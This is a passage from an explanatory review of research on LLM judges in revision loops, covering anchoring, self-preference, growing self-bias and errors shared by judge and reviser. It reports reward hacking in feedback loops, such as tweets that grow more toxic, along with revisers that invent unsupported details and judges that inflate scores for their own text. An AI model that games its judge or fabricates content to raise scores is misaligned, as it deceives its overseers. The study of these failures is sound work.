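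Later experiments changed the judge's context while keeping the text fixed. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. They gave the judge either the text alone, the text with a note that it was a revision, or the text with that note, an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier scores were random numbers below 4.

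With the full note, average scores fell by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The share of Claude's scores that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points. The drop in average score was statistically detectable for seven of the eight models, though for Llama 3.3 70B it was only 0.03 points.

GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average score of 5.00 for the text alone, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. Calling this text a revision therefore didn't raise its score. Whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made little difference.

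This kind of anchoring can't explain why the essay judge's scores went up, since the low marks from the first round should have held them down. It might help explain why they stayed up, if a high earlier mark keeps the next one high after the essay has stopped improving. That is a guess, because Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only failing scores. The choral essay is weak evidence against it, because its marks fell even though the text hadn't changed and the judge could see the earlier marks.

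Context may also affect which flaws a judge finds. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the text | 28.6% |
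| One review in the session that produced the text | 27.1% |
| Second review in that session, with the first in view | 21.7% |

The fresh session did better than the second review in the same session, and this held up over three runs, though even the fresh session found only 27% of the planted errors. Song had also claimed in the first version of the paper that the fresh session beat a single same-session review, but that result didn't hold up, and Song withdrew it after finding that the records of one run might not be genuine model output. The remaining comparison suggests that asking again in the same conversation is a poor use of a second review, although the two reviews also differed in language. It doesn't establish that a single review improves when the judge has no access to how the text was produced.

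### Side effects that the score leaves out

A feedback loop can also do harm even when the judge is right about what it scores. Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Feedback loops with language models drive in-context reward hacking*. As Jane Pan and colleagues describe the experiment, a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets also became more toxic. The experiment used simulated readers instead of people.

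The two papers use the term "reward hacking" differently. Jane Pan's group compares the judge's and the raters' measurements of one goal and looks for a growing gap. Alexander Pan's group looks at a second goal that the score doesn't include. If toxic tweets really are more engaging, a judge of engagement can agree with people exactly, with $B$ at zero, while the loop still makes the tweets more toxic.

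Lisa the lawyer is a side effect of this second kind. The essay rubric rewards vivid detail and doesn't mention truth, so a rater who follows it could score her inclusion as highly as the judge did. Comparing $J$ with $H$ can't reveal problems the rubric leaves out if both scores use that rubric.

### Human ratings of newer models

Tests in which people rate many rounds of revision are still rare. Xu and colleagues (2024) ran experiments of up to ten rounds but relied mostly on automatic metrics. For models from 2025 or later, there seems to be only one published test in which people rated every round, and it covers a single document.

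In that test, from *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for rice farmers based on a chart showing which factors mattered most in a statistical model of yields on 28 Japanese fields. In each of ten further rounds, it looked for gaps in its analysis, wrote code to fill them and updated the advice. Twelve crop scientists and 14 model judges then scored all eleven versions, in random order, on seven criteria.

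The scientists' average score rose by about a third to a peak at round 3, then fell below its starting point. The judges' scores also peaked around round 3 or 4. They were 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the scientists' on every criterion, but they ranked the rounds in a similar order (rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.90). A constant excess doesn't affect comparisons between rounds, so a developer could have used these scores to decide roughly when to stop. However, the judges apparently overrated the late rounds more than the early ones, since only the scientists' average ended below its starting point.

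Scores on five of the seven criteria rose and then fell. Conciseness scores fell from the first revision on. Scores for consideration of costs kept rising, although the dataset contains no prices and the model had nothing to base its economic arguments on. This looks a lot like the happiness essay, where the reviser invented details when asked for detail.

These judges scored the texts afterwards and gave no feedback during the loop, like the offline judge in the essay experiment, which also stayed close to the human scores over time. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a newer judge drifts when it is part of the conversation. Twelve experts can identify the best of eleven texts quite precisely, but their scores don't show whether another run would also peak at round 3. Each round also added new analysis, so the early gains don't come from rewriting alone.

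*Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues, 2026) used open models as writer, critic and editor of children's stories based on proverbs. In a blind comparison of 40 pairs, most human raters preferred the final story to the first draft in 26 pairs (65%). Chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided about 8% of the time. The result is mildly encouraging, but comparing only the first and last versions would miss a peak in between.

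Two other human checks, each on a single revision, give different results on how far to trust the judge's measure of improvement. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tests how well research agents revise their reports. Two of its researchers checked a judge's yes-or-no verdicts on 30 criteria before and after revision. They agreed with at least 95% of the verdicts on both versions, so revision hadn't made the judge less reliable. These criteria have fairly definite answers, unlike "style" or "depth".

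*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) found a larger discrepancy between judge and human scores. Decompiled code is source code that a program reconstructs from machine code, and it is hard to read. On 20 pairs of original code and a model's cleaned-up version, the judge and one blind human rater both nearly always preferred the cleaned-up version, but the gap between the judge's scores was 2.8 times as large as the gap between the rater's. Almost all the disagreement was about the original code, which the judge scored much lower than the rater did. So $B$ can grow because a judge scores the draft too low, even if it doesn't score the revision too high. With only one rater, it is hard to tell whose scores were more accurate.

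### Gains after the first revision

Most other multi-round studies of recent models use model judges to score the work. In the largest, *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each wrote data science projects and graded their own and one another's against a 26-item rubric. The writer revised twice, and the grader saw only the current submission.

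The average grade rose from 59% to 76%. The first revision added 13 points and the second added 5. About a third of the total increase came from fewer projects receiving zero, the penalty for serious faults such as passing off simulated data as real. After the first revision, 105 of 147 runs scored higher and 18 lower. After the second, 77 scored higher and 35 lower.

Many of the changes in grade between rounds may be noise. When a grader marked the same project three times, its grades differed by almost 4 points on average, and about half of the changes between rounds were within the grader's own variation. The papers also grew longer over the rounds, from a median of 3,600 words to 4,300.

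Alexander also ran the loop without feedback, and gave the writers the whole allowance of time and tool use in one session. The six models other than the writer graded the results:

| Writer | Two revisions with feedback | Two revisions without feedback | One long session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87% | 78% | 85% |
| Average of all seven | 73% | 65% | 63% |

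For the two best writers, the critiques added about one point. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, gained nine points from them, but a single long session produced most of that gain. As with the Reddit summaries, much of the gain didn't need a critique.

*PAIR-SAFE* (2026) reports a similar levelling-off for replies in mental health support conversations. Most of the improvement came with the first revision, and allowing up to four revisions brought no statistically meaningful gain over one. The share of conversations above a quality threshold kept rising slowly, but only conversations below it were revised again. The share therefore couldn't fall, and noise in the scores would lift a few more conversations above the threshold each round.

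Luck also makes the results of *LLM-REVal* (2025), in which model reviewers rejected research papers and then scored revised versions, harder to interpret. The average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 model-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written ones. Some of the rejected papers had probably received unusually harsh first reviews, so scoring them again without revision would also have raised the average.

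Model judges don't always favour the latest version. When *Refine-n-Judge* repeatedly rewrote answers without checking whether each rewrite was an improvement, GPT-4 rated some fifth versions below the second.

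## How a judge's liking for its own text inflates its scores

In the essay experiment, most of the inflation in GPT-3.5's scores seemed to come from the earlier conversation. But scores can also inflate without it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a revision loop in which the model saw only the latest version or comment. On translation, the models' scores for their own work kept rising while the quality of the translations stayed flat. Xu and colleagues attribute this to self-bias, the amount by which a model overrates its own output.

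### Two measures of self-bias

The first measure is the average difference between the judge's score $J_i$ for each of n texts and the text's true quality $Q_i$:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(J_i - Q_i)$$

When human raters supply $Q_i$, this is the average of the judge-only part, $B$.

An average of zero can hide a judge that is slightly harsh on most texts and far too generous to a few. The second measure, distance skewness, is meant to catch this. Let $x_i = J_i - Q_i$ be the judge's error on text $i$. Take every ordered pair of texts, including each text paired with itself. Add up the distances between the two errors, $|x_i - x_j|$, to get $D$, and the sizes of their sums, $|x_i + x_j|$, to get $S$. Then

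$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{D}{S}$$

Adding two errors is the same as flipping the sign of one and then subtracting. If the errors are symmetric around zero, flipping signs doesn't change their distribution, so $D$ and $S$ are equal and the skewness is 0. The skewness reaches 1 when the judge is wrong by the same amount in the same direction on every text.

Here are four invented judges, each scoring four texts:

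| Errors on the four texts | Bias | Distance skewness |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, +1, +2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, −1, −1, +3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0, +1, +3, +4 | 2 | 0.56 |
| +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2 | 1 |

For the second judge, $D$ is 24 and $S$ is 36, which gives 1 − 24/36 = 0.33.

The last judge has the highest possible skewness, but its constant excess would do no harm in a revision loop. So we learn little about revision from a high value on either measure. It is more useful to track whether the values grow from round to round.

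### Ten rounds of revision

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini and three open models (Llama 2 7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE) on translation. They report results on the other two tasks only for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

| Task | Score the model gave itself | Measure of true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Translating Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English | 0 for a perfect translation, −1 for each minor error and −5 for each major one, down to −25 | BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a reference translation |
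| Writing a text that uses about 30 given concepts | 1 if all the concepts appear, otherwise 0 | A program that searches for the words |
| Competition mathematics | 1 if the solution is correct, otherwise 0 | The known answer |

The experiment used 100 examples for each language and each of the other tasks, with up to ten rounds of revision. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a higher score.

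Self-bias grew on all three tasks. GPT-3.5 did improve on the concept task, where it included every concept in about 2% of its first drafts and about 20% of its fifth revisions, but its estimate of its own success rose much faster. GPT-4 and Gemini scored their own translations higher over the ten rounds, but BLEURT scores did not improve.

As a human check, one graduate student marked 50 Yoruba translations from each model, before revision and after ten rounds, against the reference translations.

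| Model | Human score, before → after | Model's own score, before → after | Bias, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

(Gemini's two starting scores imply a bias of about 8.4, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

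After ten rounds, all three models rated their own translations as nearly perfect, while the student rated them about as bad as before. GPT-3.5's bias grew least, but only because the score it gave itself was already close to the maximum of 0.

Fifty sentences are too few to rule out a small improvement. If the change in human score had a standard deviation of 5 points across sentences (an invented figure), the average change would have a standard error of 0.7, and a real gain of one point could go unnoticed. But a gain of 6.4 points, the size GPT-4's own scores imply, would be noticeable.

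### The diabetic mice

One of the Yoruba sentences quotes a researcher who has four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 translated it and then revised it twice:

| Version | Description of the animals | Human score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| Revision 1 | "four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −12 | −10 |
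| Revision 2 | "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | −11 | 0 |

All three versions turn the mice into rats, mistake their age for their number and reverse the medical result. The second revision says almost the same thing as the draft, with "non-diabetic" in place of "without diabetes", but GPT-4 marked the draft down by 11 points and found nothing wrong with the second revision. The other changes were cosmetic. The researcher "added" his remark in the draft, "clarified" it in the first revision and "elaborated" in the second.

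In a second run, GPT-4 received feedback on the sentence from InstructScore, a model that could see the reference translation. The feedback gave the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correct wording. After two revisions, GPT-4's translation described four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic, and the human score had risen from −11 to −1. As with the checklists in *RefineBench*, the model could correct its answer once it knew where the errors were.

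### How much of the growth is self-bias

Accepting only higher-scored revisions raises the judge's score even if the reviser only rewords the text, as in the earlier example of selection. Here the final score was the highest of up to eleven, and the highest of eleven normal draws averages 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. Selection alone could therefore produce GPT-4's 6.4-point rise if the scores had a standard deviation of about 4, which is less than the penalty for one major error. The calculation is rough because the scale stops at 0, but it means the rule could account for the whole rise.

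Xu and colleagues also tested selection without revision. Each model wrote several translations of each sentence and kept the one it scored highest. Llama 2's bias rose from 8.75 with a single translation to 20.9 with the best of 32. Bias also rose with the number of translations for the other two open models, apart from a dip for Mixtral at four translations.

Most of the translation results also use BLEURT scores instead of human ratings. Xu and colleagues converted these scores to the human scale by matching percentiles across 28,125 translations that people had already rated. That makes the two distributions alike, but an individual translation can still get the wrong score. The human check also showed a lack of progress, though it covered one language and used one rater.

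A more basic problem is that inflated scores may not reflect a preference for the judge's own text. A judge with weak Yoruba will miss errors in anybody's translation, and the student had a reference translation that the judge lacked. One further test partly addresses this. A separate translation system translated 100 Yoruba sentences, and GPT-4 and Gemini scored the results lower than BLEURT did. Each model then paraphrased the translations. The quality fell, but the models scored the paraphrases as improvements, so their bias rose. GPT-3.5's bias rose too. This looks like a preference for their own wording, or for some quality it has more of, such as smoothness.

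### What did improve

As GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini revised their Yoruba translations, their scores for fluency and understandability rose steadily on UniEval, another trained metric, but nobody asked human readers whether they noticed an improvement.

They might well have. Most people who need a translation can't read the original, so they would see only that the English had become easier to read. Their score $H$ would rise along with the judge's, and neither score would reflect the change from mice to rats.

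Larger model size limited the bias somewhat. In the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, the bias levelled off after the fifth round, while it kept growing in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. All these models date from 2023 or early 2024.

### Recognising one's own text

A judge shows self-preference if it favours its own texts more than their quality warrants. To establish this, an experiment has to compare how the judge treats its own texts with how it treats texts by people or other models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models show self-preference because they recognise their own writing. They mean only that a model can pick out its own text, not that it has a sense of self.

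GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles and then compared their summaries with those written by the other models and by people. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. Further training on 500 examples brought GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. In another test, the researchers named the source of each summary in the prompt. Swapping the names reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of the two sets of articles, but made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

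Panickssery and colleagues call this initial evidence. A trait such as wordiness might both help a judge recognize its own text and raise the score it gives, without recognition causing the higher score. They also didn't measure which summaries were better. They point out that when two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, their average preferences for their own added up to more than 100%, so at least one of them was wrong on some articles. But the choices often depended on the order of the summaries. Swapping it changed Llama 2's choice in 89% of pairs, and even GPT-4's in 25%.

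Recognition also doesn't easily explain the effect of the revision loop. The same model usually writes both the draft and the revision, so a bonus for its own text would go to both and cancel. The bonus would matter when someone else wrote the draft, as with the college essays, because only the revision would get it.

### Familiar wording

A preference for familiar wording could grow with each round, if every rewrite replaces some phrases with ones the model finds more likely. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, where the model gives token $w_t$ the probability $p(w_t)$ after reading the ones before it,

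$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t)\right)$$

If the model gives every token a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10. Lower values mean the text is closer to what the model would have written.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared model verdicts with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. Most of the open models tested favoured answers with low perplexity, and four of the six did so more than people did. For most of them, whether the judge had written the answer itself made little difference. A model's own answers had lower perplexity on average, so a bias towards familiar text would look like self-preference even if the judge could not identify its own answers.

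Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight models they measured. Familiarity also leaves much unexplained in other settings. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied a judge that compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, so perplexity accounted for just 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. With the difference in perplexity held fixed, the judge still favoured English answers over Chinese ones.

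In one example from the chatbot study, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 lists some, and GPT-4 does the same after a caveat that it can't see the objects around the user. The human voter preferred the plain list, while GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that a strong model may reward answers for following habits it learned in training, such as stating a caveat first.

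### When the text really is better

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. Wataoka and colleagues tried to allow for this by measuring how often GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with people. It agreed 94.5% of the time when people voted for GPT-4's answer and 42.5% of the time when they voted for the other answer. The researchers take the difference, 0.520, as GPT-4's self-preference.

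That figure is weaker evidence of favouritism than it seems, because people had voted for GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. Suppose that GPT-4's answer was better in 94% of them, and that each vote had a 93% chance of going to the better answer. People would then vote for GPT-4 88% of the time, and more than half of the votes against it would be mistakes. A judge that always chose the better answer would agree with 99.5% of the votes for GPT-4 and 46% of the votes against it, which gives a self-preference of 0.54 without any favouritism.

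Tasks with known answers avoid this problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual questions and code. The researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on the mathematics problems, that answer was correct 97% of the time. When its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because the model was seldom wrong. Models that were better at a task tended to choose their own answer more often when it was wrong, although reasoning at length before the verdict reduced this tendency.

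For open-ended text, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference by subtracting a "gold" judge's preference for a model's answers from the model's own, so errors in the gold judge's preferences carry over into the estimate. If a model picks its own answer in 70% of pairs and the gold judge picks that model's answer in 60%, the self-preference is 10 percentage points.

Even a judge that wrongly picks its own answer may have no special liking for it. It failed the question, so it may be guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's answer that had lost to the same opponent. If the judge favours the substitute just as much, authorship isn't the reason. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference was left after subtracting this baseline. The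 remainder varied widely:

| Judge and task | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code | 25.8% | +10.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| GPT-4, summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-4, summaries of XSUM articles | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

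The last two rows are from a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' news experiment, with GPT-5 deciding which summary was better. On the articles where GPT-4's summary was worse, GPT-4 was more lenient towards other models' poor summaries than towards its own. There were only 59 and 104 such articles in the two rows, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general preference for its own work.

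The 10.4% is only partly reassuring for a revision loop, because the other 89.6% still consists of votes for worse text. This baseline also subtracts part of the preference that could inflate revisions' scores, since a judge that favors familiar wording will favor it in other models' text too.

Newer models still show self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether outputs met requirements that a program could also check. They measured how often each judge marked a failed requirement as met, then divided the rate for its own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 20 for GPT-5.

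GPT-5's ratio needs careful interpretation because its verdicts were 97% correct overall, and a judge that almost never errs on other models' code can get a very high ratio from a modest number of errors on its own. A strong model's programs also tend to fail on the harder tests, which are more difficult for any judge, but Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after they control for difficulty. On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.5. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges, while the two Llama models judged their own answers more harshly than other models' answers.

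Self-preference was more severe when judges compared two texts than when they scored one at a time. A loop that has the judge choose between the old and new versions may therefore be more prone to it, at least when the judge didn't write the old version.

Better writing can't fully explain why judges favor their own text, because models that write weak answers favor theirs too. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank medical answers and found that judges ranked their own an average of 1.22 places higher than outside judges did. The Qwen models wrote the weakest answers in the panel and still ranked them higher than the outside judges did. A win rate would have hidden this bias, because a weak answer can stay near the bottom even with an inflated score. Qwen 3.5 122B inflated its own scores more than all but one of the other judges, yet its answer won only 30.2% of its comparisons.

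### Accepting corrections to one's own draft

If a model overrates its own writing, it might also resist correct changes to it. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. They collected drafts that broke an instruction. For each, they prepared one small edit that, according to the program, fixed the fault and broke nothing else.

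The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, with its draft in view. A different model judged the same edit in a new conversation. Neither model was told that a program had verified the edit.

| Author of the draft | Other model rejected the fix | Author rejected it | Author minus other, in points (95% interval) | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.8% | 13.7% | +4.9 (−4.9 to +14.7) | 34 |
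| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 15.8% | 17.5% | +1.8 (−17.5 to +19.3) | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.8% | 15.8% | −14.0 (−29.8 to 0.0) | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.6% | 15.4% | −28.2 (−53.8 to −7.7) | 13 |
| All | 20.4% | 15.3% | −5.1 (−12.9 to +2.7) | 85 |

Overall, the models that wrote the text rejected slightly fewer correct fixes to it than the other models did, but the difference could easily be chance. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude an effect smaller than about 13 points.

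The comparison mixes the effect of authorship with differences in strictness, so its interval, which allows at most 2.7 points of extra resistance from authors, is hard to take at face value. All four authors rejected between 14% and 18% of the fixes. The differences come almost entirely from the other models, which happened to be much stricter about Llama's drafts than about GPT-4o-mini's. Leaving out Llama's 13 drafts shrinks the overall difference from −5.1 to −0.9 points. Having every other model judge each draft would separate the two effects.

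Author models gave a reason each time they rejected a fix, and in 38 of 39 cases they cited a flaw in the edit. One edit, for example, added a required name to a limerick but spoiled the rhyme scheme. That may have been a good reason to reject it, since the program checked only whether the text followed the instructions. These reasons are weak evidence about favouritism, though, because a model asked to act as an editor is unlikely to say that it just prefers its own version.

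Guey and Bougault chose four mid-tier models because stronger models make too few mistakes on these instructions. The edits were also small and ready-made. GPT-4's own feedback didn't produce a correct fix for the mice, so GPT-4 never had one to reject.

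## Errors that the judge and the reviser share

A judge that does not favor its own writing can still approve a bad revision, because it may miss the same errors that the reviser missed. Those errors stay in the text while the score rises for other reasons.

### How many errors get past both models

Suppose that 20% of drafts contain an error and the judge misses 20% of errors. Then 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of drafts keep an error that the judge doesn't detect. But a judge's miss rate usually comes from a test on many kinds of errors, and it may be different for the errors that this generator makes. If the judge misses 60% of those, 12% of drafts keep an undetected error.

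The judge can miss a much larger share of the errors left after revision than of all errors, even if the two models have nothing in common, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 100 errors, half of them easy to find and half hard. The reviser fixes 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the judge notices the same percentages. Each model therefore misses 50 errors. If their misses were independent, both models would miss 25 of the same errors. But the reviser leaves 5 easy errors and 45 hard ones, and the judge misses 10% of those easy errors and 90% of those hard ones, which makes 41. The judge therefore misses 50% of all errors but 82% of those left after revision.

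A developer who tests a judge on first drafts will overestimate how well it checks revisions. The problem would be worse if the judge and the reviser had learned the same mistakes from similar training.

### Planted errors and real complaints

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether a judge recognises a fix that the reviser needed help to make. They started with answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests, such as programming tasks, mathematics questions and logic puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash then planted an error in each answer in four different ways, which gave 2,000 faulty texts:

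- It reversed a cause and its effect.
- It left out a crucial detail. In one example, a database command loses the condition that limits it to inactive users, so it deletes all of them.
- It swapped a name, number or code library for a related but wrong one.
- It inverted a logical condition, such as "greater than".

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual complaint that gave the correction, as a user might. People checked 64 of the faulty texts and found that 92% were clearly wrong.

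A reviser rewrote each faulty text twice, once with the complaint and once without it. The large reviser was Gemini 3 Flash and the small one was Qwen3-8B. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged which revision was better. In a separate step, it was shown the correction and decided whether each revision had fixed the error.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints that real users had made to chatbots. They kept only complaints that would apply to anyone who asked the same question, which excludes, for example, a complaint that a pasta recipe isn't vegan.

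| | Large reviser, planted errors | Large reviser, real complaints | Small reviser, planted errors | Small reviser, real complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed with feedback | 95.6% | 89% | 80.8% | 53% |
| Fixed without feedback | 86.3% | 70% | 49.2% | 26% |
| Judge preferred the version with feedback | 27.2% | 32.5% | 51.2% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the version without feedback | 37.8% | 55.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
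| Cases where only the feedback version was right | 205 | 215 | 574 | 274 |
| Judge chose the right version in those cases | 54.6% | 34.0% | 80.8% | 54.0% |

(The paper's text gives slightly lower fix rates for the small reviser on planted errors, 77.9% and 42.7%.)

With the large reviser, feedback led to more fixes, but the judge preferred the versions written without it. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because when both versions fix the error, the one without feedback may be better in some other way. The 205 cases where only the feedback version was right are a clearer test. The judge chose the correct text in 54.6% of them and the faulty one in 39.0%, and called the rest ties.

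These few cases account for most of the judge's overall preference for the versions without feedback. If it had chosen correctly in all 205, those versions would have led by only 33.8% to 31.9%, instead of 37.8% to 27.2%.

### Missing an error that the judge can recognise

The same judge was almost perfect at the easier task of choosing between o3's original answer and the faulty copy. It chose the original between 96.6% and 99.4% of the time, depending on the type of error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to detect. But here the judge could compare two nearly identical texts, which makes a missing detail easy to see, and it preferred the complete answer in 98.7% of the pairs with an omission.

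These results also rule out the explanation that the judge lacked the knowledge to recognise the 205 errors. If the percentages cover the same 2,000 texts, the judge failed to choose the original in only about 30 pairs. Even if all 30 were among the 205, it recognised about 85% of those errors when nothing else in the text had changed. Two separate revisions, however, differ in many places besides the planted error.

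Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge gives too much weight to style. They had a model classify the main change in each revision. Feedback shifted the changes towards facts, completeness and logic, while revisions made without feedback more often changed tone, length or formatting.

The large reviser's failed revisions were also revised a second time, with or without feedback. The judge preferred the text that had gone through two rounds without feedback by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the other text had fixed the error, the judge chose the corrected text 34.2% of the time. A preference for polish would explain this, but that was not tested by changing a text's style while keeping its content the same.

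### Do the judge and the reviser fail on the same problems?

To test whether a model judges badly where it also revises badly, the researchers had the large reviser, Gemini 3 Flash, judge pairs of texts that it had not written and that had a known right answer. These were the small reviser's 574 pairs in which only the feedback version was right.

Gemini 3 Flash chose the right text 87.7% of the time on problems it had fixed without feedback, and 72.2% of the time on problems it had fixed only with feedback. Self-preference can't explain this difference, because Qwen3-8B wrote both texts in every pair.

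The second group contains at most 205 problems, and would contain about 60 if the two revisers' difficulties overlapped only by chance. Even with 60, the difference would be about two and a half standard errors. It remains unclear whether Gemini 3 Flash has particular gaps or these problems are just hard for any model. The invented example with easy and hard errors would produce the same pattern.

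A stronger judge helped only when the reviser was weak. Qwen3-8B, the small reviser, chose correctly 67.6% of the time on its own 574 pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 80.8% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, the large reviser, chose correctly 54.4% of the time on its own 205 pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as accurate, at 54.6%.

Both of those models come from Google. In a small extra test, the reviser was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and the judge chose the right version in 95.2% of the cases where only one was right. GPT-OSS-20B fixed about as many errors without help as Qwen3-8B did (48.5%), so a weaker reviser doesn't obviously explain the judge's much better score. Probably few cases had only one right version, because the test covered about 400 faulty texts and feedback raised GPT-OSS-20B's fix rate by only 6.2 points. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the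 54.6% as typical of all models.

### How far to trust these figures

A model decided which revisions had fixed the error. The researchers compared samples of its decisions with human decisions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 on the planted errors but only 0.24 on the real complaints.

This makes the 34% on real complaints very hard to interpret. The judge preferred the large reviser's feedback version in 32.5% of all real complaints, and in almost the same share, 34.0%, of those where the labels marked that version as the only correct one. Either the judge ignored the fixes, or the labels were too unreliable to identify the cases that had one. On the planted errors, the judge preferred the feedback version 27.2% of the time overall and 54.6% of the time when only that version was correct, so there it clearly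 responded to correctness, though not enough.

Nobody measured which version people prefer. The researchers tried a small human comparison but found it too difficult because the texts were long and covered many specialist subjects. The figures therefore compare the judge with correctness and do not directly measure the human score $H$. Ordinary readers, like the judge, might well choose the polished text with the hidden error.

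Google's models also planted the errors, wrote the large reviser's texts, chose between them and checked the fixes. An error typical of Gemini could be unusually easy or hard for another Gemini model to find.

### Models that give the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions allow a broader test, because thousands of answers from hundreds of models are already public. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, called Helm, by Stanford. For each pair of models they calculated

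$$\text{agreement on errors}=\frac{\text{questions where both give the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions where both are wrong}}$$

Measuring agreement only on the questions that both models got wrong matters, because two very accurate models agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |
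| Average agreement found | 42.3% | 60% |

On Helm, two models from the same company agreed about 2 points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect, as two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two of average accuracy. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company and a shared architecture each added about 7 points, and greater accuracy added about 5.

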